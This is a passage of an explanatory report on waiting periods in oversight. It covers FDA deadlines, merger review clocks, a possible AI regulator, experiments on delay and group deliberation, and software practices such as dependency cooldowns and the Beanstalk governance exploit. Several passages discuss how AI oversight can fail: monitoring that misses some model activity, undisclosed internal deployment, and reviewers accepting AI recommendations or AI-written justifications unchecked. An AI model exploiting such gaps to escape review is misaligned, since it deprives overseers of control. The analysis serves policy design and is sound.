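The FDA also has deadlines for reviewing a drug once a company has finished its trials and wants to sell it. In the 1970s and 1980s, critics complained that the agency took too long to approve drugs. Under a 1992 law, companies began to pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to finish nine out of ten reviews within six months for drugs that promised a major advance and within 12 months for others. In 1997, the 12-month limit became ten months. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for staff.

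In March 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved near a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. They counted a drug as having a problem if it left the market for safety reasons or received a new "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label. The rate was 14% for drugs approved near the deadline and 3% for the others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

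The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers, as Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter replied in July with a 151-page memo and released his data. He admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. In the corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious problems, compared with 5% of 226 others.

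Those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few data errors can change them substantially. Even if every entry is now correct, chance alone means the true risk near a deadline could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 6.5 times the risk at other times. The two sides also seem to have counted deadlines differently, because the corrected data place only 28% of the drugs near a deadline, while Throckmorton referred to a vast majority.

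*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) returned to the question with more data, first examining when the FDA approved 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month limit, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about 12 times as likely as in the eighth. There was no such peak before the limits existed, and when the limit for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to ten, the peak moved with it. This is strong evidence that the deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions.

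They then compared the safety records of 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, adjusting for the disease, the year, the company's experience and how new the treatment was. The odds of a later black box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. Both estimates are very imprecise, and the paper's figures imply 95% ranges of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

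Reviewers may have rushed the last steps. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to consult outside advisers and that they hurried to finish the drug labels, which tell doctors about risks. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA was less likely to hold a public meeting of expert advisers on a drug after deadlines took effect. Once reviewers miss a deadline, they are under much less pressure to finish quickly, because the drug no longer counts toward the target.

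Another explanation is that reviewers approve the easiest drugs early and reach the deadline with the doubtful ones, which would have more problems later even if nobody had rushed. But the comparison group also included drugs approved after the deadline, many of which were presumably more difficult still. Carpenter and colleagues also found a similar result when they compared the deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992.

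FDA economist Clark Nardinelli and his colleagues Schick and Lanthier argue in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 analysis contained clear errors and ignored obvious differences between the drugs. When they corrected the data and adjusted for those differences, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Neither side was neutral, since the FDA had a reputation to defend and Carpenter and colleagues were defending their own earlier finding.

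The deadlines clearly caused approvals to bunch up, but whether the bunching made drugs less safe is unsettled. There were so few withdrawals and warnings that one more statistical adjustment could easily make an effect disappear, whether or not it was real. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that the deadlines may have been worthwhile overall, because patients got useful drugs sooner.

### Minimum waits and maximum review times

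Each 30-day clock sets both a minimum wait for the company and a maximum review time for the agency. The company can't go ahead before the 30 days end, but it may do so that day unless the agency has acted.

| Decision | Earliest the company may act | Time limit for the agency | If the agency does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a drug trial | After 30 days, or sooner with FDA permission | 30 days to prevent the start | The trial may begin |
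| Completing a merger | After 30 days, or sooner if the agencies end the wait | 30 days to make a second request | The companies may merge |
| Selling a new drug | When the FDA approves it | A target of six or ten months | The drug stays off the market |

Agencies can still intervene after the first two time limits expire. The FDA can suspend a trial that has begun, and the merger agencies can sue after a deal has closed. But by then volunteers have taken the drug or the companies have combined their businesses.

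A fixed clock becomes a problem when the workload grows. In fiscal year 2021, the number of deals open to a second request more than doubled, from 1,580 to 3,413, while the number of second requests rose only from 48 to 66. The share of deals that drew one fell from 3.0% to 1.9%. It seems likely that some deals escaped a closer look because the staff ran out of time. The additional deals may have been mostly harmless, but the share of deals worth at least $1 billion grew that year, and in 2025 the very largest deals drew second requests most often.

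When proposals arrive faster than reviewers can examine them, the default decides what happens to the rest. Suppose reviewers at an AI regulator can examine 20 proposals a month and stop half of the harmful ones they examine. If 40 proposals arrive each month and go ahead after 30 days unless somebody objects, half go unexamined, and d falls from 50% to 25%. If proposals need approval instead, d stays at 50%, but the queue grows by 20 every month. After six months, 120 proposals are waiting, including any urgent safety repairs. Developers would soon complain about the shortage of reviewers, which is hidden when proposals go ahead by default.

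A deadline for approval does not solve this, because the regulator could meet it by approving proposals hastily, or by refusing them on the last day and sending the work back to the developer.

Merger law has a better solution. The agency can stop the clock on a particular deal by asking for information, and the clock doesn't restart until the companies provide it. The wait is short for most deals and long for the few that worry reviewers. Stopping the clock also gives the companies a reason to answer quickly. The US government's 30-day window for AI models doesn't let officials stop the clock.

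An agency that can stop the clock by asking questions could keep asking them to delay a deal it dislikes, and politicians may press it to hurry. The law firm Akin (2026) reports that second-request investigations have become shorter under the Trump administration, which wants faster merger reviews. The staff may be asking better questions, or they may be asking fewer. Shorter reviews help merging companies in either case, but they would help customers only if the questions have improved.

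How much reviewers can do in 30 days also depends on what they receive on the first day. In February 2025, the merger agencies introduced a longer form that required more detail about companies' markets and ownership, so that staff could spot problems during the initial waiting period. A federal court struck it down a year later. The agencies have appealed, but they have gone back to the old form, which is nearly 50 years old and which they consider inadequate. An AI regulator could likewise gain more from complete test results at the start than from a few extra days.

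### What an AI regulator would need

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask whether the FDA's methods would work for frontier models. They describe drug regulation as a combination of required tests and the power to refuse approval. Companies test their drugs properly because they need approval, and the results let reviewers use their power sensibly. A company with other drugs in development also has a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA.

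Drug reviewers know most of the harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have standard ways to measure the damage and estimate how often it happens. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anybody can yet measure the most serious risks from AI or estimate their likelihood in this way. Testers who attack a model to find its faults tend to look for dangers that people have already imagined. Similarly, banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

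An AI regulator could still do useful work without a full list of harms. Problems with chemistry and manufacturing are the most common reason for holds on drug trials, and reviewers can often find them by reading the application. The equivalent for AI might be a test that the developer ran on an older snapshot of the model, or a monitoring system that doesn't cover all of the model's activity. Reviewers could look for such problems within 30 days and hold the model until the developer fixed them.

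The FDA's power to hold a trial for lack of information would be harder to copy. Drug developers can consult guidelines on roughly how much evidence is enough. Without an agreed standard for frontier models, a cautious or hostile regulator could always demand one more test. To avoid another dispute like the one over Fable 5, the regulator would need to publish its standards before it used this power, even if the first version was crude.

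The regulator would also need to define the product. A drug stays the same molecule from the trial to the pharmacy, whereas a developer or customer can change an AI model by training it further or connecting it to new tools. The regulator would have to decide which changes restart the 30 days, just as a company that votes twice on a proposal would have to decide which edits between the votes restart its waiting period. Frequent changes also make it harder to combine evidence, because the regulator may learn little about one version from an incident with another.

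The regulator would need to hire and fund enough staff. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that nobody watches AI developers nearly as closely. The FDA's drug center more than doubled its staff between 1981 and 2005, to 2,395 people, and by 2008 drug companies' fees covered about half the cost of reviewing new drugs. Frontier developers could easily afford similar fees. But the history of the drug deadlines suggests that cutting the regulator's budget whenever it missed a target would be unwise.

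The merger clock's most useful feature for AI oversight is the regulator's power to demand data, though companies sometimes resist even a second request. Amedisys, a home health company, agreed to a $1.1 million penalty after the Justice Department accused it of falsely certifying that it had answered the department's requests in full. An AI regulator would have even more trouble getting data, because developers keep inconsistent records of their internal tests and some of the evidence may never have existed. Developers in the United States have begun to give outside evaluators access since Carpenter and Ezell wrote their paper, but mostly by choice.

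The regulator also has to know there is something to ask about. A new medicine is hard to sell in secret because doctors and insurers have to hear of it, while a developer can use a new AI model internally for months without telling anyone. Carpenter and Ezell suggest looking for the enormous amounts of computing power that developers use to train frontier models. This would help the regulator find the largest models, but not smaller changes that make an existing model more dangerous.

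Approval can also come with conditions, such as further tests after release, but these are hard to enforce. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed only 26. A regulator that approved an AI model on day 30, on the condition that its developer test it again by day 60, might wait a long time for the results unless the approval expired without them.

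Carpenter and Ezell think governments could overcome many of these obstacles with experience. When the federal government began to regulate medicines in 1906, it could only remove harmful ones from sale. In the 1930s it gained the power to review new drugs before they went on sale, and in 1962 it began requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked. But each of those steps followed new science or a crisis, and they warn that an AI catastrophe could be hard to recover from.

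## Experiments on delay and deliberation

The 30-day waits for drug trials and mergers come with trained reviewers and legal powers, so their records can't isolate the effect of waiting. Laboratory experiments can come much closer, because researchers give people the same choice, make only some of them wait, and compare the results.

### Ten minutes after an unfair offer

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people usually refuse very low ones, and anger seems to be a large part of the reason.

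Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students at Maastricht University play this game in pairs for 10 euros. In half of the pairs, the second player answered as soon as the offer appeared. In the other half, she saw the offer and spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire before answering. The acceptance rate for offers of 1 euro was 0% without the delay and 66% with it. For offers of 2 euros, it was 16% without the delay and 75% with it.

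The questionnaire's content made no clear difference. Some students answered neutral questions, such as their favorite color, while others solved puzzles or gave their views on social justice. The percentages are based on few people, because each version had only 42 pairs and many proposers made better offers. In the paper as published in 2011, Grimm and Mengel give broader figures. Under 20% accepted low offers at once, and 60% to 80% accepted them after the delay. The gap is too large to be explained by chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

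It is also unclear whether the delayed decisions were better. People who accepted earned more money, but people who refused punished a greedy proposer, which they may have wanted to do. Grimm and Mengel ask which choice shows what a person really prefers, but do not answer.

The delay gave proposers an advantage. If they offered 1 euro and the other player had to wait, they could expect to earn about 5.94 euros (66% of 9), more than the 5 euros from an equal split. Without the wait, they could expect to earn nothing from the same offer. Proposers knew in advance whether there would be a wait and offered slightly less when there was, though that difference may be due to chance.

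Waiting periods can therefore calm critics who should be heard. Grimm and Mengel mention public bodies that announce bad news on Friday afternoons so that nobody can react until Monday. An AI company could do the same by announcing that it will remove a safeguard but taking comments only in the second week, when its angriest critics have moved on. Staff and outsiders should be able to record objections from the first day.

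### A day to reconsider a refusal

*Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008), an online experiment with 1,250 people, found a much smaller effect from a longer wait. Proposers could split ten units equally or keep eight and offer two. The other player accepted or refused, and only then learned that they could change their answer 24 hours later.

For some pairs, each unit was worth one euro in cash. For the others, each unit was a lottery ticket with a small chance of winning 500 euros, also worth one euro on average. Oechssler and colleagues used the lottery to imitate high stakes without paying for them.

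| Payment | People offered two units of ten | Refused at first | Refused after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 94 | 40 (42.6%) | 37 (39.4%) |
| Lottery tickets | 112 | 31 (27.7%) | 23 (20.5%) |

Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling-off works when people see the stakes as high, but the evidence for this is thin. In the lottery group, 11 people switched from refusing to accepting and three switched the other way. That is significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, which excludes the possibility that a wait could increase refusals. In the cash group, nine switched to accepting and six to refusing. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

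Anger doesn't seem to have disappeared overnight either. After 24 hours, people who had received the unfair offer still reported more anger and envy than people who had received an equal split. Most people in the lottery group who switched said that two tickets were better than none. They may have been just as annoyed as before but given the money more weight.

The effect may be small mainly because people had already answered. Grimm and Mengel's students made their only decision after the wait, whereas these players were deciding whether to reverse an earlier one. Oechssler and colleagues acknowledge that people may be reluctant to reverse a decision, and 86% of those who got the unfair offer gave the same answer twice. The experiments differ in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, a review panel should not vote or say which way it leans until the wait is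 over. The problem also affects the two-vote rules in legislatures, where members vote publicly before the wait begins.

### An hour between learning and choosing

People also make impatient choices when they are calm, such as putting off a small job today even though it means a larger one tomorrow. *Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2016) tested whether a wait reduces this kind of impatience.

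The 122 online workers each received $20 for a session of about three hours. They counted the zeros in tables of zeros and ones, which took roughly a minute per table. Each person divided the tables between two working hours and had the rest of the session free. Postponing usually meant more work. When the penalty for postponing was largest, a worker could do 40 tables in the first working hour, 60 in the second, or a mixture. Nobody could finish the session early or earn more, so the only reward for working sooner was doing less work overall.

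Imas and colleagues divided the workers into four groups, which differed in when they learned the terms, when they chose and when they started work.

| Learned the terms | Chose | Started work | Average tables in the first working hour, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | At the start | Immediately | 30.4 |
| At the start | An hour later | Immediately after choosing | 35.4 |
| At the start | At the start | An hour later | 31.6 |
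| After an hour | After an hour | Immediately after choosing | 29.1 |

People who had an hour between learning the terms and choosing put 17% more work into the first hour than those who chose at once. They chose to do all the work in the first hour 73% of the time, compared with 46% for the other group.

The last row of the table matters most for oversight. The participants in that row also waited an hour, but they saw the terms only at the end, and they chose no more patiently than people who hadn't waited. An AI company would get the same result if it announced a two-week wait but sent reviewers the test results on day 13. The waiting period should start when the decision-makers receive the file.

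The result is surprising in economic theory. In a common model of impatience, people multiply the burden of any later work by a factor β, which is less than one, so later work seems lighter than it is. Someone choosing between work now and work in an hour compares

u(x) with β × δ × u(y)

where u is the unpleasantness of the work, x and y are the amounts, and δ is ordinary discounting for time. An hour later, the same person faces the same comparison, with one block of work immediately ahead and one an hour off. The wait should therefore change nothing, unless people settle on a plan at the start and stick to it. The third group tested that explanation by choosing an hour in advance, and its choices were much closer to those of the first group than of the second.

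Imas and colleagues conclude that people used the hour to imagine what each option would be like. They estimate β, the weight people give to later work relative to immediate work, at about 0.91. For people who had no time to think, they multiply this weight by a further 0.84, which lowers it to about 0.77. By these estimates, lack of time to think distorted the choice more than ordinary impatience did.

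The workers were at home and could have asked a friend for advice, so Imas and colleagues repeated the main comparison with 72 people in a laboratory, without phones or conversation. The wait again increased early work, this time by 14%. It did not improve people's answers to three trick questions that they saw only after the wait. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many say ten cents, but the answer is five. People who had waited averaged 2.00 correct answers and those who had not averaged 1.97, a difference that could easily be chance. The hour helped with the decision people could think about while they waited, but it didn't make them more careful in general.

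In a third experiment, 258 customers of a grocery store in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, each received a coupon for flour that gained a bag for every day they kept it, up to five bags. When customers could use the coupon immediately, 25% took a single bag that day. When they had to wait until the next day, 9% took a single bag at the first opportunity. This comparison is less reliable because the first group was already in the store while the second had to come back, though most customers came every day anyway. But the choice involved a staple food rather than an artificial task.

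These choices resemble a developer's decision to skip a repair before launch and face a bigger one afterwards. A wait might help managers picture the later work more clearly. Unlike anger at an unfair offer, this shortsightedness doesn't need a provocation, so it could affect even a release planned for months. The experiments don't show how much of the effect would remain when a rival is about to launch, because no participant lost anything by waiting.

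### Hard choices

Deciding whether an AI model is safe to deploy also requires people to weigh many facts. In the 2000s, the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues argued that people make such complex choices best if they stop thinking about them and do something else for a while. They believed that the unconscious mind can handle more information than conscious thought. If this were right, a waiting period could improve a hard decision even if reviewers did no work on the proposal during it.

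In six early experiments by supporters of the theory, 62% of people chose the best option after a distraction, compared with 31% after deliberating. Other researchers often failed to find any difference. In *On making the right choice* (2023, first appeared in 2015), Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues tested the theory on 399 psychology students under the conditions its supporters considered most favorable.

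The students saw 12 facts about each of four cars or four apartments, for two and a half seconds per fact. The best option had nine good features, the worst had three, and the other two had six each. Every student made one choice after thinking about it and another after three minutes of word puzzles. They picked the best option 58.2% of the time after thinking and 61.9% of the time after the puzzles, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

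Nieuwenstein and colleagues also combined 61 results from published experiments, including their own. On average, distraction had a small advantage of 0.15 standard deviations. But the studies that found a clear benefit were mostly small, which suggests that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Correcting for this reduced the advantage to 0.018, which is practically nothing. Such corrections are rough, but the largest experiment also suggests that distraction has little or no advantage.

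Extra time for conscious thought didn't help either. Half the students had to think for three minutes, while the rest could stop when they liked and took 23 seconds on average. The first group chose correctly 59.4% of the time and the second 56.9%, again no clear difference. The first group said they had needed only about 37 seconds.

The task was partly a test of memory, because only the names and pictures of the options stayed on the screen. Having three minutes doesn't help someone recall a fact they have forgotten. A reviewer who can reread test results, run another test or ask the engineers a question has much more to gain from extra time.

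In the ultimatum game and the table-counting job, a delay let people reweigh information they already had. People choosing between cars or apartments lacked facts that they could not get by waiting. Making people wait 10 or 20 seconds before answering trick questions has not reliably improved their scores either, but asking them to explain their answers, or training them to notice common mistakes, has. A company that wants better judgments about a model's safety should therefore decide what reviewers must do during a wait before it debates how long the wait should last.

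### What changes when a group decides

Imas and colleagues banned conversation in the laboratory, and in the 24-hour experiment only one of the people who changed their answer had discussed it with anyone. A board or safety committee will discuss the proposal during the waiting period, and that discussion can improve or worsen its decision.

The main benefit of a committee is that its members know different things. Suppose three reviewers are deciding whether to release a model. They all know the same three reasons to release it, and each knows two reasons against that the others haven't heard, so each favors release. Together they have six reasons against, and would probably refuse if they shared them all. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and they use such tasks to study how groups pool information. Groups often fail these tasks because they spend much of their time on facts that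 everybody already knows.

Probability explains part of the failure. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A reason that all three reviewers know then has a 65.7% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7³), compared with 30% for a reason that only one of them knows. The table shows how many reasons the committee would hear on average, out of three for release and six against.

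| What the committee does | Reasons for release | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| Meets once | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Waits two weeks, then meets once | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Meets twice | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Meets once, after each member lists what they know (p = 90%) | 3.0 | 5.4 |

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that members neither forget nor learn anything during the wait. It also treats the second meeting as a fresh start, which overstates the meeting's value because people tend to return to topics they have already discussed. But it shows why an idle wait doesn't help committee members share what they know, and why a written list might help more than another meeting. Telling members who tested what should also help, because they would then know whom to ask.

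Discussion can also make a group's views more extreme, an effect called group polarization. When most members already lean toward release, most of their arguments will favor it, and each member hears new reasons for what they already believed. Members may also want to show that they share the group's view. A team that spends two weeks discussing its own launch could become more confident without learning anything about the model.

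A waiting period gives a committee time to correct for this, but someone has to use that time. The company could bring in reviewers from outside the team, or ask each member to write down a judgment privately before the first discussion. Written judgments conflict somewhat with the earlier advice not to vote before the wait ends, because people may cling to a judgment once they have written it down. Asking members to list facts and concerns privately, without a verdict, would avoid most of that problem.

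Groups are sometimes less hotheaded than individuals. Oechssler and colleagues cite evidence that groups are more willing to accept unequal offers in the ultimatum game. Discussion might therefore calm a committee that is angry about an incident, but it might still push a confident committee further toward release.

### Waiting before accepting an AI's advice

Reviewers increasingly rely on proposals or evidence produced by an AI model. For example, an engineer may have to approve AI-written code, or a safety committee may read a model's own summary of thousands of test transcripts. Reviewers can easily accept a fluent recommendation without checking it. In response, a company could disable the approve button for a minute or hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has had time to study the case.

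With the button disabled, the reviewer already has the AI's answer and may simply wait for the minute to pass, whereas hiding the answer means she has to look at the case without it. The experiment with the tables suggests that she should have the full case from the start, since people gained nothing from an hour's wait when they didn't know what they were deciding. The company could also ask for her own answer before it shows the AI's. But many people in the 24-hour experiment stuck to their first answer, and a reviewer might do the same when the AI is right and she is wrong.

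More skepticism doesn't always produce better decisions. Suppose that an AI model recommends approving 100 changes and ten of them are harmful. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation is right 90 times. If a forced wait makes her more suspicious, she might stop six of the harmful changes but also reject nine of the 90 good ones, which would make her right 87 times. Ignoring the time lost, the wait is still worthwhile if approving a harmful change does more than one and a half times as much damage as rejecting a good one. That is likely for a change that weakens a safeguard and much less likely for a correction to a help page.

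The best waiting period would make a reviewer suspicious of the recommendations that deserve suspicion. Requiring a written reason for each approval seems more promising than a timer, given what happens with trick questions, but a reviewer can now ask the AI that made the recommendation to write the reason. A company could instead ask for something harder to produce without reading the file, such as the test result that worries her most and where she found it. It could then check a few of these answers against the file.

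None of the experiments described above involved advice from an AI model, so applying their findings to AI oversight means inferring from how people use time in other settings. The balance between the benefits and drawbacks of waiting will also shift as models improve. If the AI is wrong in one case out of 1,000, a reviewer will seldom find a mistake however long she waits, and she may stop looking.

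### From students to safety committees

The players in these experiments risked very little. A person who refused two lottery tickets gave up about a 1-in-250 chance of 500 euros. A board that delays a frontier model may give up a lot of revenue, and one that releases a dangerous model may do enormous harm. People facing such stakes might think hard without being made to wait, so a mandatory wait would help less than it did in the laboratory. They might also be under so much pressure that a few days make no difference.

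Board members also have reputations to protect. An executive who has argued for a launch in front of colleagues, or promised investors a date, will find it much harder to change position than an anonymous player who doesn't have to explain herself. The low rate of changed answers after 24 hours may therefore be a better guide to how boards behave than the large effect of the ten-minute questionnaire.

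The waits were also short, none longer than a day, and no participant faced them repeatedly over months. Multiplying the effect of a one-day wait won't give the effect of a 14-day wait. Busy reviewers might not open the file until day 13, and a committee on its fiftieth waiting period may treat it as a formality. But the online workers cooked, read and watched television during their one-hour wait and still chose more patiently, so people may not need to think about a decision throughout the delay to benefit from it.

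A large AI company could run a more relevant experiment on itself. It could take old proposals whose results it already knows, remove details that would reveal those results, and randomly assign each proposal to a panel that decides the same day, a panel that has the file for a week, or a panel that waits a week and gets the file on the last day. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the reviewers had used the time. If the share of correct decisions rose from 50% to 70%, the company would need about 93 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible for a company that makes hundreds of changes a year, but probably not for a team of five.

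## Waiting periods in small software teams

A team of five makes too few big decisions to run that experiment. It also has no safety committee, and anyone who reviews a colleague's change has to stop their own work to do it. But many open-source projects are about as small, and some of them have used waiting periods for years.

### Votes and comment periods

The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that supports many open-source projects, has a short waiting period for formal votes. Someone who wants to release a new version of a program posts the proposal to the project's mailing list. Members of the project's management committee answer +1 for yes, −1 for no or 0 for neither. The vote should generally stay open for at least 72 hours so that people in every time zone can take part.

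A release needs at least three +1 votes from the committee and more +1 than −1 votes, according to Apache Training's *Decision Making*. In a vote on a code change, a single −1 is a veto that nobody can overrule. But the veto doesn't count unless the objector gives a technical reason, such as a security hole that the change would open. This makes it hard to block a change without reading it.

Most changes never go to a vote. Under what Apache calls lazy consensus, a contributor announces a change and goes ahead if nobody objects. Projects vote only on decisions that need official approval, such as releases and new members. DataLad's *Decision making process* allows 72 hours for ordinary votes and 120 hours for those that affect the project's foundations, such as replacing its whole codebase.

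The programming language Rust has a ten-day wait called the final comment period. People have usually discussed the written proposal at length before a member of the Rust language team has a bot create checkboxes for the team to tick. Before the wait starts, all but two members must approve, according to a 2018 forum post, *Fortifying the process against feature bloat*, and any member can file a concern. The ten days include at least five business days, and the team advertises them widely so that outsiders can raise last objections.

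These ten days are usually quiet. Much of the scrutiny comes just before them, because many members first read a proposal in full when they have to tick the box to sign off. According to the forum post, members also file concerns quite frequently at that stage. In Rust, the required sign-off therefore prompts the careful reading, and the wait mainly serves people who don't have to sign off.

With this order, people who have approved something in public may be reluctant to change their minds, as in the 24-hour bargaining experiment. Rust partly makes up for this by letting one new concern send the proposal back to the previous stage. Small groups have used waits like these for a long time, which shows that the waits are practical but not that they improve decisions.

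### Waiting before installing other people's code

Better evidence supports a different kind of wait. Most software contains packages of code that other people wrote and published in a public registry. Tools such as GitHub's Dependabot check the registry and propose an update when a new version appears. An attacker who steals a package author's password can publish a malicious version, and these tools may spread it to thousands of projects before anyone looks at it.

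In September 2025, an attacker published poisoned versions of more than a dozen packages that together had over two billion downloads a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reports that these versions were available for about two hours. Waiting a day before updating would have been enough for a team to avoid them.

That November, the programmer William Woodruff examined ten such attacks. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that in eight of them, someone caught the bad version in less than a week, so a seven-day delay would have protected a project from most of the attacks. GitHub reviewed 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026 and also concluded that a delay could have filtered out most of them.

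Both counts probably overstate the delay's effectiveness, because they include only attacks that somebody discovered. A week's delay would not stop a backdoor that still hasn't been noticed. GitHub accepts that a delay does little against dormant backdoors or sabotage by a package's own author. In *On dependency cooldowns*, a reply to Woodruff, the blogger insanitybit (2025) says that delays are easy but doubts that they really solve the problem. Delays are still a low-effort defense against fast attacks, which seem to be common.

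In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day delay the default for Dependabot version updates (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Updates that fix a known security flaw still go through immediately. This exception is easier to apply than most waivers because it depends on a published security notice rather than someone's claim that a change is urgent.

Few projects had chosen a delay before it became the default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot had adopted one. Of the general delays in force in April 2026, 64.3% were exactly seven days. Many projects acted after a warning from a security scanner, and one such scanner, zizmor, flags any delay under seven days by default. Seven-day delays may therefore be common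 more because of that setting than because of research on attacks.

### What happens if everyone waits

Waiting to install a new version of outside code works partly because other people install it first. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that those people become unpaid testers who get hacked so that more cautious users don't. He suggests that if everyone waited a week, nobody would be left to warn of an attack.

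How serious this is depends on who finds the attacks. Suppose attackers publish 100 poisoned versions in a year. Automated scanners and security researchers catch 80 of them within three days by inspecting the code, and the other 20 are discovered only a day after people start installing them. If only one team waits three days, it avoids all 100. If every team waits three days, they all avoid the 80 but install the other 20 on the same day. They are still safer than with no delay, but less safe than a team that waits alone.

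Paterson proposes that registries hold new versions of a package in a queue before anyone can install them, so that nobody has to be an unwilling tester. The operating system Debian has long done something similar. New versions first go to a branch called "unstable", whose users know they are getting less-tested software, and normally move to the next branch after two to ten days, depending on urgency.

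A small team that builds its product on another company's AI model can use the same kind of delay. If the team waits a week before switching to a new version, other customers may find the worst faults first. But they won't find problems specific to the team's product, such as mistakes the new version makes about the team's own refund policy. Nobody outside the team tests the changes it makes to its product either, so delaying those changes achieves little unless a colleague reviews them.

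### Time locks and the Beanstalk theft

Some blockchain projects use software to enforce a waiting period. These projects often manage other people's money through programs that run on a shared public ledger, and holders of a digital token vote on changes to the programs. A time lock delays an approved change for a fixed period, often several days, before it can take effect. During that time, anyone can read the change, and users who distrust it can withdraw their money. Some projects also let a trusted group cancel the change.

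A time lock is harder to ignore than an office policy because the software blocks the change until the waiting period ends. But if there is a faster way around it, the lock guarantees only that shorter wait. Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency, normally put proposals through a full voting period. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* describes an emergency route that let a proposal take effect at once if it was at least 24 hours old and had two-thirds of the vote.

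In April 2022, an attacker submitted malicious proposals to the Beanstalk project, waited a day, and briefly borrowed enough money to control the vote. The proposals passed and took effect immediately, and users lost about $77 million, according to Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022). The development team was able to pause the system, but did so only after the money was gone.

The emergency route put its wait in the wrong place. The proposals were public for a day, but the votes that passed them appeared only at the last moment. A further delay between the vote and the payment would have given the developers time to use their power to pause. The route also allowed far too much. An emergency normally calls for switching something off or repairing it, so a route that skips the usual wait should not be able to empty the account.

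### How many changes are waiting at once

A small team may worry that waiting changes will pile up. The size of the pile follows from Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues:

number waiting = arrivals per week × weeks of wait

Little's law gives the long-run average number of pending changes, however irregularly they arrive. A team that makes 20 changes a week and holds each for two weeks will average 40 pending. If it holds only one change in 20, it will average two.

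The number of pending changes stays at 40, unlike the queue at an overworked regulator, which keeps growing. After the first two weeks, the team still completes 20 changes a week. Having so many changes pending at once causes trouble because any two may conflict, and n changes form n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. For example, one engineer might rename a setting while another writes a change that relies on the old name. Each change works when its author tests it, but the product breaks when both take effect.

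| Rule | Changes held each week | Pending on average | Pairs that could conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change in 20 waits two weeks | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Every change waits two weeks | 20 | 40 | 780 |
| Every change waits two weeks, and AI tools double the team's output | 40 | 80 | 3,160 |

If 1% of pairs of pending changes conflict, a team with 40 pending changes has about eight conflicts to resolve, while a team with two will rarely have any.

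Engineers may also combine many small changes into one proposal so that they wait only once. If each change has a 5% chance of being faulty, a bundle of 40 has an 87% chance of containing at least one fault. When something breaks, the team has to search 40 changes for the cause, or withdraw them all and lose the good ones. Octopus Deploy's *Continuous Delivery Office Hours E6* adds that developers will have started other work by then and will remember the oldest changes less well. Octopus Deploy has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells software for releasing changes quickly, but the arithmetic supports the argument.

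Urgent repairs can be delayed even when the waiting period is waived. If an engineer wrote the repair on top of other changes that are still waiting, they must rewrite it before releasing it separately.

### Outside approval and failed changes

The research group DORA studied a related burden, approval by people outside the team. For *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people, mostly engineers and managers. They estimated how often their organization released code, how long a change took to reach users, what share of changes caused failures, and how quickly the organization recovered from failures. DORA used the answers to sort respondents into four performance levels.

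Respondents whose organizations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It found signs that extra approvals led to larger, less frequent releases, and that these failed more often. It recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change, with automated tests to catch common faults.

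The link between approval and poor performance is partly built into the measure, since approval takes time and slow delivery helps put a respondent in the lowest group. The finding about failures matters more, but it is weaker than it looks because respondents estimated their own failure rates and the survey covers a single point in time. DORA observes that organizations often add approvals after something goes wrong. If troubled organizations are more likely to require approval, approval could prevent some failures and still appear useless in a survey.

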